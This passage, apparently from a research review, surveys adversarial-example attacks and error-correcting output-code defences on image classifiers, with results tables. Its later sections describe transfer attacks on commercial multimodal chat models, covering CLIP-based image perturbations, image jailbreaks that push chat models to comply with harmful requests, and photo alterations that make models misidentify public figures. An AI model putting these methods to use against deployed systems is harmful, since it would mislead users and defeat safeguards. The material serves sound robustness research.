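| 32-bit code, four networks | 89.1 | 57.4 | 89.8 |
| 64-bit code, four networks | 89.6 | 60.1 | – |
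| One-hot, adversarially trained | 87.1 | 47.0 | 92.5 |

On CIFAR-10, neither the code nor the separate networks helped much alone, but together they outperformed the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The combination used no adversarial training and was more accurate on unaltered pictures.

### An attack on the raw outputs

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reduced the 57.4% accuracy to below 5% at the same pixel limit. The first clue that the original attack was weak was another of Verma and Swami's results, an accuracy of nearly 40% with a pixel limit of 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no ten-class classifier can do much better than guessing. An attack that leaves 40% accuracy must therefore be missing adversarial examples. Verma and Swami had instead taken the fall in accuracy at large limits,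 shown in the same graph, as evidence against gradient masking.

The cause was the arithmetic after the last layer. If a network's raw output for some bit is 10, applying tanh gives a number so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. The derivative of tanh, 1 − tanh², then comes out as exactly 0, so the attack gets no gradient from that bit. The released code also took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy, which made the calculation even less stable.

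The successful attack avoids these operations:

1. Remove the squashing functions and the first logarithm, and compute the class scores from the raw outputs.
2. Replace cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which compares the right class's score with the best wrong one. This lowered accuracy to below 20%.
3. Aim at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points, and keep any adversarial example found along the way. This brought accuracy below 5%.

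Like the margin loss, the hinge loss works because its gradient at the raw outputs depends only on the right and wrong codewords, not on how confident the network is.

In a transfer attack, these precautions matter only when the coded network is the substitute. If the coded network is the target, the attacker never computes its gradient, so the faulty arithmetic gives no protection. The attack then tests only whether the code has changed the classifier's decisions.

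### Imitating a coded ensemble from its labels

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) reports this test on nine defences, including Verma and Swami's 32-bit ensemble. The adversarial examples come from a substitute, an ordinary network with four convolutional layers and ten softmax outputs. The attacker holds between 1% and 100% of the target's training images and replaces their labels with the target's predictions. The attacker then trains the substitute on the relabelled images and enlarges the set over four rounds with the method of Papernot and colleagues.

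The attacker sees only the predicted class, not the 32 outputs, but the class is enough because it determines which images count as adversarial. If a one-hot network with ten outputs assigned every possible image to the same class as the coded ensemble, any adversarial example for one would also fool the other. A real substitute copies the ensemble's predictions imperfectly, especially away from the training images. The code can make copying harder only by moving the decision boundaries to places that an ordinary network has trouble learning.

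The table gives percentage accuracy under the untargeted momentum attack, the strongest of the six methods against the undefended networks.

| Share of training images | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, coded | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, coded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 79.3 | 93.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| 25% | 59.7 | 41.4 | 13.5 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 28.1 | 10.7 | 19.8 |
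| 75% | 39.2 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| 100% | 25.9 | 22.9 | 11.1 | 18.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the coded ensemble did worse than no defence against every attacker except the one with 1% of the data. That attacker starts with 500 images, and its substitute seldom fools even the undefended network. On Fashion-MNIST, the code gained 6.82 points on average, but an attacker with at least a quarter of the data still fooled the coded ensemble about four times in five.

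Results against other attack methods are more mixed. On CIFAR-10 with all the training data, the coded ensemble was 9.1 points better than the undefended network against a single gradient-sign step and 3.3 points better against projected gradient descent. With 25% to 75% of the data, it was 9 to 10 points worse against projected gradient descent.

Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who sends no queries and trains the substitute on the original labels. These are the untargeted results on CIFAR-10:

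| Attack on the substitute | Undefended | Coded | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient-sign step | 44.3 | 57.4 | +13.1 |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 45.3 | 55.6 | +10.3 |
| Projected gradient descent | 45.5 | 55.4 | +9.9 |
| Momentum | 38.4 | 38.1 | −0.3 |

A test with only the first three attacks would have shown a gain of 10 to 13 points, but the gain disappears against momentum, which an attacker would use. Kim and colleagues' MNIST results therefore call for caution, because they come from a single gradient-sign step. The momentum comparison is slightly unfair to the code, because the coded ensemble was 3.7 points less accurate on unaltered photographs. Allowing for that, the momentum attack may have done about three points less damage to it. On Fashion-MNIST, the code still helped against momentum, with accuracy of 43.6% compared with 35.1% without it.

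The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the one-hot explanation. Without any queries, a one-hot substitute fooled a target with a 32-bit code as often as it fooled a one-hot target.

The architectures also differ. The undefended CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-56, while the coded ensemble was four much smaller networks, which may have had more in common with the small substitute. Mahmood and colleagues chose small networks because each predicts only some of the bits. A one-hot ensemble of the same small networks would have been the right control.

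For the same reason, the deficits of 3 to 18 points don't show that the code does harm. The study also includes an ensemble of three one-hot ResNet-56 networks, trained to spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes. This ensemble did 11 to 22 points worse than the single undefended network against the same momentum attack with label queries and at least a quarter of the data. Mahmood and colleagues had no adequate explanation for this. Deficits this large also occur without a code, so it is safer to conclude that the code gave no dependable protection.

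### Members that fail separately

If the four networks shared too many weaknesses, one remedy is to make the ensemble's members more different. In *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, Song, Kang and Tay (2021) follow Dietterich and Bakiri's advice to separate the codebook's columns as well as its rows, and treat a column and its opposite as the same split. For three classes, the columns 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 both separate the first class from the other two, so an image that fools one classifier will probably fool the other. Song and colleagues then train 30 binary classifiers jointly, adding a loss term that rewards less confident outputs. The classifiers are far from independent, because they share eight of their nine residual blocks and the last layer.

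Song and colleagues tested transfer from an outside substitute, using 392 altered pictures of German traffic signs that other researchers had made on a separate convolutional network. The coded model classified 79.6% of them correctly, compared with 48.2% for a one-hot ResNet-20. On ordinary signs, the figures were 97.2% and 95.5%. The 31-point gap on the altered pictures is far too large to be sampling error, and it is the best transfer result for an error-correcting code here.

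However, this attack was fixed in advance, whereas Mahmood and colleagues trained a substitute on the target model's answers and chose the attack to suit the target. The comparison also lacks a one-hot model with 30 branches, so the branching or the extra loss term could explain some of the gain. Song and colleagues also report low transfer between the binary classifiers. This matters for error correction, but it doesn't show how well the whole model resists attacks from an outside substitute.

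Song and colleagues' white-box figures look too high. With a pixel limit of 0.04 on CIFAR-10, they report 71.6% accuracy for their model and 63.1% for Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble. Verma and Swami's own attack had reduced that kind of ensemble to 51.5% at a smaller limit of 0.031. Song and colleagues removed the logarithm and switched to the hinge loss, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends, but they kept tanh in the decoder.

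Their results also conflict with each other. In the experiments with adversarial training, the same coded model has an accuracy of 59.6% at a limit of 0.03. Every change within 0.03 is also within 0.04, so if the two tests used the same trained network, its true accuracy at 0.04 can't be above 59.6%, and the attack that left 71.6% at 0.04 must have missed many adversarial examples. This makes the reported benefit of adversarial training hard to interpret. It raised the coded model's accuracy to 69.4%, compared with 51.9% for an adversarially trained ResNet-20. They didn't test the coded model with adversarial training against transferred examples.

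Philippon and Gagné used a completely separate network for each bit. Their codewords were random, with a minimum distance between the rows of the code matrix and between its columns. The table gives white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 16-bit code, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 and an attack that keeps any successful example it finds at an intermediate step.

| How the 16 classifiers share their early layers | Accuracy under attack |
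| --- | --- |
| In groups of four | 1.4% |
| In pairs | 7.1% |
| No sharing | 26.4% |

The accuracy of an ensemble of 16 independent one-hot networks fell to about 0%, so the gain doesn't come from the number of networks alone. The classifiers have to solve different problems and learn their features separately. Philippon and Gagné also counted how many bits the attacks flipped. When the classifiers shared layers, the most common count was the minimum distance between codewords. With independent classifiers, the counts spread towards the smallest number of errors that can defeat the code.

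Longer codes didn't help. The best independent ensembles with 32 and 64 bits kept 25.0% and 23.6% accuracy, respectively, under the strongest attack with a pixel limit. Philippon and Gagné think the cause was the code's columns, each of which splits the classes into two groups. With only ten classes, it gets harder to keep the splits far apart as their number grows.

Unlike Philippon and Gagné, Song and colleagues found that their model did better with shared layers (71.6%) than without them (51.1%). They attribute the lower figure to overfitting in the unshared version, which is much larger. Philippon and Gagné's result is more believable, because the 71.6% probably comes from a failed attack.

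Philippon and Gagné then added adversarial training. An attack on the whole ensemble needs to fool only some of the classifiers, so the others would train on changes that weren't designed to fool them. They therefore attacked each classifier separately during training. This raised accuracy under attack to 41.6%, versus 34.2% when they trained with attacks on the whole ensemble. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.8% to 80.7%.

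These gains are more credible than the earlier ones, although the attacks didn't target each wrong class in turn or restart from several random points. Those steps had cut the accuracy of Verma and Swami's ensemble from just under 20% to below 5%. Philippon and Gagné also ran no transfer attacks. An ensemble of independent classifiers might well resist examples made on an outside substitute, since each change would have to fool several classifiers trained on different splits. The adversarially trained version needs a test against an adversarially trained substitute in particular, because examples made on such substitutes transfer unusually well.

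### Learned codes and larger labels

Chou and Chen let the network learn its codebook from the data. On CIFAR-10, their most robust version was 14.5% accurate under projected gradient descent, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. On traffic signs, the figures were 13.0% and 1.8%, but the learned code reduced accuracy on unaltered signs from 92% to 58%. Like Chen and colleagues, who tested high-dimensional labels, they used only white-box attacks, so neither study shows whether its encoding reduces transfer. Chou and Chen also didn't adapt the attacks to the new decoder. Even by these figures, the learned codes are less robust on CIFAR-10 than Philippon and Gagné's random ones, though the networks and attacks differ.

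### Using the redundancy to detect attacks

A code can also detect an attack without correcting it. Görnhardt and colleagues use the redundancy of Hadamard codes this way. A simple detector would abstain when the output is far from every codeword, as Shi, Hsu and Bishop's ensemble does. If two 16-bit codewords differ in eight places and an attack flips five of those bits, the output is five bits from the original codeword and three from the other, so a detector that tolerates at most two wrong bits would reject the image.

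If the attack flips all eight bits, the output is a perfect codeword of the wrong class, and the redundancy can't be used to detect the attack. Philippon and Gagné's counts suggest that this is a real danger when the classifiers share layers, because the attacks most often flipped exactly the number of bits that separate two codewords. Independent classifiers should make detection easier. Transfer attacks might also be easier to detect, since an attacker who doesn't optimise on the target can't check whether every bit has flipped. Zhao and colleagues' exact-match rule succeeded on MNIST, which supports this to a degree, although their substitute was not trained on the coded network's outputs.

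Mahmood and colleagues tested two other defences that can reject images, an option they did not give Verma and Swami's ensemble. The stronger one combines eight networks, each with its own secret transformation of the input, and names a class only if all eight agree. Against the momentum attack with label queries and all the training data, it avoided errors on 92.6% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 25.9% for the undefended network. Rejection helps because a rejected picture counts as a failed attack, and a rejected query gives the attacker no class name for training the substitute. However, the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 17 percentage points.

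## Transfer between models whose outputs have nothing in common

In nearly all the experiments with output codes, the substitute and the target had the same classes, regardless of the codewords used. Models with no classes in common are a harder test of the claim that a shared encoding causes transfer.

Two digit classifiers may use different codewords for the same ten digits. An animal classifier and a room classifier have different classes, even if both use one-hot labels. Other models don't choose from a fixed list of classes. A chat model writes text, and an image encoder returns an embedding, a vector of numbers that lies close to the vectors of similar images. Kim and colleagues' argument holds only if the true class fixes the signs of the logit gradient in both models, so it can't apply to a picture of a monkey if the substitute has no class for monkeys.

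Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, tested different codes for the same messages. One network turns each message into a short radio signal, and a second network recovers the message from the noisy signal. Each pair of networks learns its code together, so the substitute pairs, which the attacker trains separately, have different codes. A disturbance computed on one pair raised the error rate of four others from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.7%. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the disturbance had a quarter of the signal's energy and the test did not compare it with a random disturbance of equal energy. Also, the learned code is the second network's input, and that network's output is still a choice among the same messages.

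### Attacks made on a chest X-ray classifier

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) used ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the substitute model for an untargeted attack on ImageNet classifiers. They trained a generator, a network that alters any picture it receives, to change ChexNet's answers on X-rays, paintings or comics, and then applied it to ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the ImageNet classifier changed its answer when each pixel could change by at most 16/255.

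| Alteration | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 33.8 | 25.8 | 23.3 |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 62.1 | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 66.5 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Generator trained on comics | 67.8 | 51.8 | 50.4 |

Every generator beat random noise, although the one trained on X-rays beat it by less than nine points on two of the three targets. A shared architecture doesn't explain the transfer, because the ImageNet DenseNet-121 was the hardest target to fool even though ChexNet is also a DenseNet-121.

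Naseer and colleagues also report success rates of up to 99%, but with generators trained against ImageNet classifiers, which have the same classes as the targets. With a perturbation limit of 10/255, a generator trained on comics fooled VGG-19 88.8% of the time when the substitute was an ImageNet ResNet-152, and 48.5% when it was ChexNet. The different classes may explain only part of this gap, because ChexNet was also trained on X-rays instead of photographs.

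### Stand-in classes

A targeted attack needs more preparation, because the substitute has no output for the answer the attacker wants. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, use a related class from the substitute's own list instead:

1. Send the target unaltered images of every class that the substitute knows. Record the answers in a table with a row for each of the substitute's classes and a column for each of the target's.
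2. Choose the wrong answer that the target should give, for instance "snake". Find the substitute's class that the target most often labels "snake", for instance lizard. This is the stand-in class.
3. Take an image that the target classifies correctly, for instance of a monkey, and alter it on the substitute towards the class lizard.
4. Submit the altered image. The attack succeeds if the target answers "snake".

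The target has no lizard class but must still choose one of its classes, and its choice indicates which of them share features with lizards. The attacker does step 1 only once, and it requires only label queries on ordinary images. The tables were very similar for targets with different architectures, so they seem to depend mainly on the data.

Inkawhich and colleagues carried out step 3 in two ways. The output-layer attack is a momentum attack that lowers the substitute's cross-entropy for the stand-in class. The feature attack uses intermediate features, the numbers that the substitute computes in its middle layers. For each chosen layer ℓ, they train a small extra classifier that estimates, from the features f_ℓ(x), the probability that an image belongs to the stand-in class s. The attack then changes the pixels to raise the average over these layers of

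p(s | f_ℓ(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_ℓ(x + δ) − f_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖f_ℓ(x)‖.

The first term makes the features resemble those of the stand-in class. The second moves them away from those of the original image, but its weight η was 0.00001 or less. The attacker changes only the pixels, unlike in the experiments where Gupta and colleagues altered the features directly.

### Two ways to divide ImageNet

In their first tests, Inkawhich and colleagues grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones and gave 15 to the substitutes and 15 to the targets. In the easier split, both sides had related classes, such as house cats on one side and big cats on the other. In the harder split, the substitutes had all the dogs, while the targets had all the cats, cars and trucks. The attacks took ten steps on two substitutes together, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

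The table shows results for nine of the 21 pairs of classes, averaged over six targets. Each cell gives the percentage of images that the target misclassified, followed by the percentage that it assigned to the desired class.

| Split | Desired answer | Stand-in | Output-layer attack | Feature attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier | Dog | Spaniel | 27.6 / 13.8 | 75.4 / 69.2 |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 26.3 / 6.2 | 75.8 / 65.3 |
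| Easier | Snake | Lizard | 31.6 / 12.3 | 69.8 / 56.5 |
| Easier | Beetle | Spider | 24.5 / 2.5 | 45.9 / 5.7 |
| Easier | Large vehicle | Boat | 25.2 / 1.1 | 59.9 / 2.1 |
| Harder | Large vehicle | Train | 29.5 / 8.1 | 60.8 / 44.8 |
| Harder | Spider | Insect | 28.2 / 7.0 | 55.7 / 44.4 |
| Harder | Clothing | Musical instrument | 27.2 / 8.5 | 43.8 / 8.2 |
| Harder | Fungus | Fruit | 25.5 / 2.2 | 51.7 / 5.6 |

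If wrong answers were spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, an error rate of 60% would put about 4% in each. The best pairs are far above that. The attack on boats caused errors in 60% of cases, but the wrong answer was almost never "large vehicle", even though the targets often gave that label to ordinary pictures of boats. A strong match in the table therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will produce the intended label.

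Transfer also depends on the starting image. With lizard as the stand-in, the target models classified 84% of the monkey pictures as "snake", but only 32% of the clothing pictures.

Inkawhich and colleagues say their best success rates are comparable to the roughly 50% that targeted attacks reach between ImageNet networks with identical classes. This comparison is generous, because the ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes and theirs choose among 15.

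### From ImageNet to Places365

A fairer comparison comes from Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, because it has a few classes in common with ImageNet. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked three Places365 networks from three ImageNet networks and aimed at twenty scene classes. Eight of these also exist in ImageNet, such as carousel and volcano. The other twelve needed a stand-in, for instance a mountain tent for "campsite". These are the averages of their results for the two groups, in percent:

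| Desired class | Output-layer attack: errors | Desired answer | Feature attack: errors | Desired answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Also in ImageNet | 58 | 3 | 89 | 44 |
| Not in ImageNet | 58 | 2 | 84 | 26 |

When the desired class was missing from ImageNet, the feature attack caused nearly as many errors as it did for shared classes, but it produced the desired answer much less often. The size of this drop is uncertain, because success rates ranged from 21% to 81% among the shared classes and from 7% to 60% among the others. The best stand-ins for missing classes were a mountain tent (59.5%) and a four-poster bed for "bedchamber" (55.3%). The worst were a geyser for "hot spring" (6.6%), a beacon for "lighthouse" (12.7%), a swing for "playground" (12.9%) and a daisy for "florist's shop" (13.1%). A beacon and a lighthouse are almost the same thing, so even a very close match in meaning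 doesn't ensure a high success rate.

The feature attack also did far better on the shared classes, so its advantage doesn't come from avoiding mismatched labels. Ten steps may have been too few for the output-layer attack, since the targeted attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark used 300 steps.

### Attacks on chat models

A chat model that accepts pictures usually contains an image encoder, and a language model generates an answer from the encoder's vectors and the user's question. Recent attacks mostly use CLIP as the substitute. CLIP is a public pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The attacker alters one picture so that its embedding moves towards that of another picture the attacker has chosen, which requires no list of classes.

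*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on 1,000 pairs of pictures with a limit of 16/255. Each chat model described both the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success. The table gives the average success rate on six commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

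| Attack | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of Attack | 0.1 |
| AnyAttack | 0.6 |
| M-Attack | 34.8 |
| MPCAttack | 58.9 |
| Jia and colleagues' attack | 75.0 |

All five attacks used the same substitutes, pixel limit and number of steps, so the near-zero success rates of the first two reflect weak attacks rather than a barrier in the targets' outputs. Those rates also suggest that GPT-4o rarely scored an attack as successful by accident. In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five newer models. Its success rate averaged 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

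The threshold of 0.5 is fairly lenient. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a score of 0.9 and recorded a 0.0% success rate for four earlier attacks on similar models. But their average scores were 0.06 or less, so most of those attempts would have failed at 0.5 too.

The attack in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached 77.1% on ten commercial models with three CLIP encoders as substitutes, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack with the same three. Nie and colleagues' attack uses several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last. They had compared CLIP with the image encoders of two open chat models, using centered kernel alignment, and found that the closest match was not at the last layer. This fits the success of intermediate features in Inkawhich and colleagues'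 tests, but Nie and colleagues' attack has other new parts that could explain much of the gain.

An ordinary one-hot classifier can also serve as the substitute. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes attacks made on a ResNet-50 and tested on twelve chat models, which were asked to name the main object in one word. A modified version of the attacks consistently outperformed the originals on both open and closed models, so the chat models must share at least some of the classifier's weaknesses.

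Models with different outputs may still have similar components. Jia and colleagues note that many chat models use CLIP or a related encoder. The encoders of the commercial models are unknown. A shared encoder would make transfer easier, but then the networks' internal components would explain the transfer, rather than their output codes.

These models are also trained with one-hot labels. CLIP learns to pick the right caption from a batch, and a language model learns to pick the next piece of text. But they pick from different lists, so the labels can't make their gradients agree in the way Kim and colleagues describe.

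### Image attacks that fail to transfer

Two models can produce the same kind of output without sharing a weakness. Gupta and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, on image jailbreaks, which are pictures altered to make a chat model comply with harmful requests. The jailbreaks worked on the models used to make them but seemingly not on other models, although all of these models write text.

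Text attacks transferred better. Gupta and colleagues optimised a text string on two open chat models at a time and tested it on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that models with the same underlying language model were easier to attack. Their explanation is that all models receive the same text, whereas an image reaches the language model as vectors in that model's own internal representation, which may be rotated relative to another's. Image jailbreaks did transfer between models whose representations were closely aligned.

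This explanation alone wouldn't predict the success of the CLIP attacks, which also use pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks that change what a model recognises in a picture transfer well because different architectures share low-level visual representations, while attacks that change how the model behaves transfer unreliably. An attacker who makes a street look like a market to the target's image encoder doesn't need to know how the target's language model represents markets, because the target's own components pass the error on to the language model.

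Visible text made even attacks on recognition harder. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed against every model they tested. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not when the user asked what the article said about the person. Pictures of medicine packages needed a limit of 32/255, compared with 8/255 for most of their other pictures. The target can also get information from the printed words, which are harder to disturb through CLIP.

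*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that, among models that match pictures with captions, attacks can transfer from one model to another but not in reverse. Misaligned gradients therefore can't be the only reason transfer fails.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

Zhang and colleagues measured targeted and untargeted success on the same pictures. They altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person pass for each of the other nine, then asked four chat models who was in them.

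| Model | Failed to name the right person (%) | Named the chosen person (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 | 22.2 |

Different outputs may not be the cause of this large gap, because targeted attacks are also less successful between many classifiers with identical classes. The Places365 results are better evidence that a mismatch matters, because the attacks with and without a shared class used the same substitutes and targets.

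The shared-feature account may explain this. To cause an error of any kind, an attacker only has to disrupt features that the target relies on, so the two models need not share any classes. To cause a particular error, the attacker has to add features of the desired answer, and a substitute with a fixed list of classes may have no class that represents them well. CLIP largely removes this limitation because the attacker can use any picture as the goal. This may be why targeted attacks from CLIP reach 75% on chat models, while attacks using stand-in classes averaged 26% on Places365. However, a similar description is also easier to obtain than one exact label out of 365.

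Attacks can therefore transfer between models that don't share an output code. Sharing a code doesn't guarantee strong transfer, even when the classes are the same, as the attacks between Kim and colleagues' coded digit classifiers showed. A mismatch in outputs can still protect a target model from attacks that aim for a specific wrong answer, especially if the attacker's substitute has no close equivalent of that answer.
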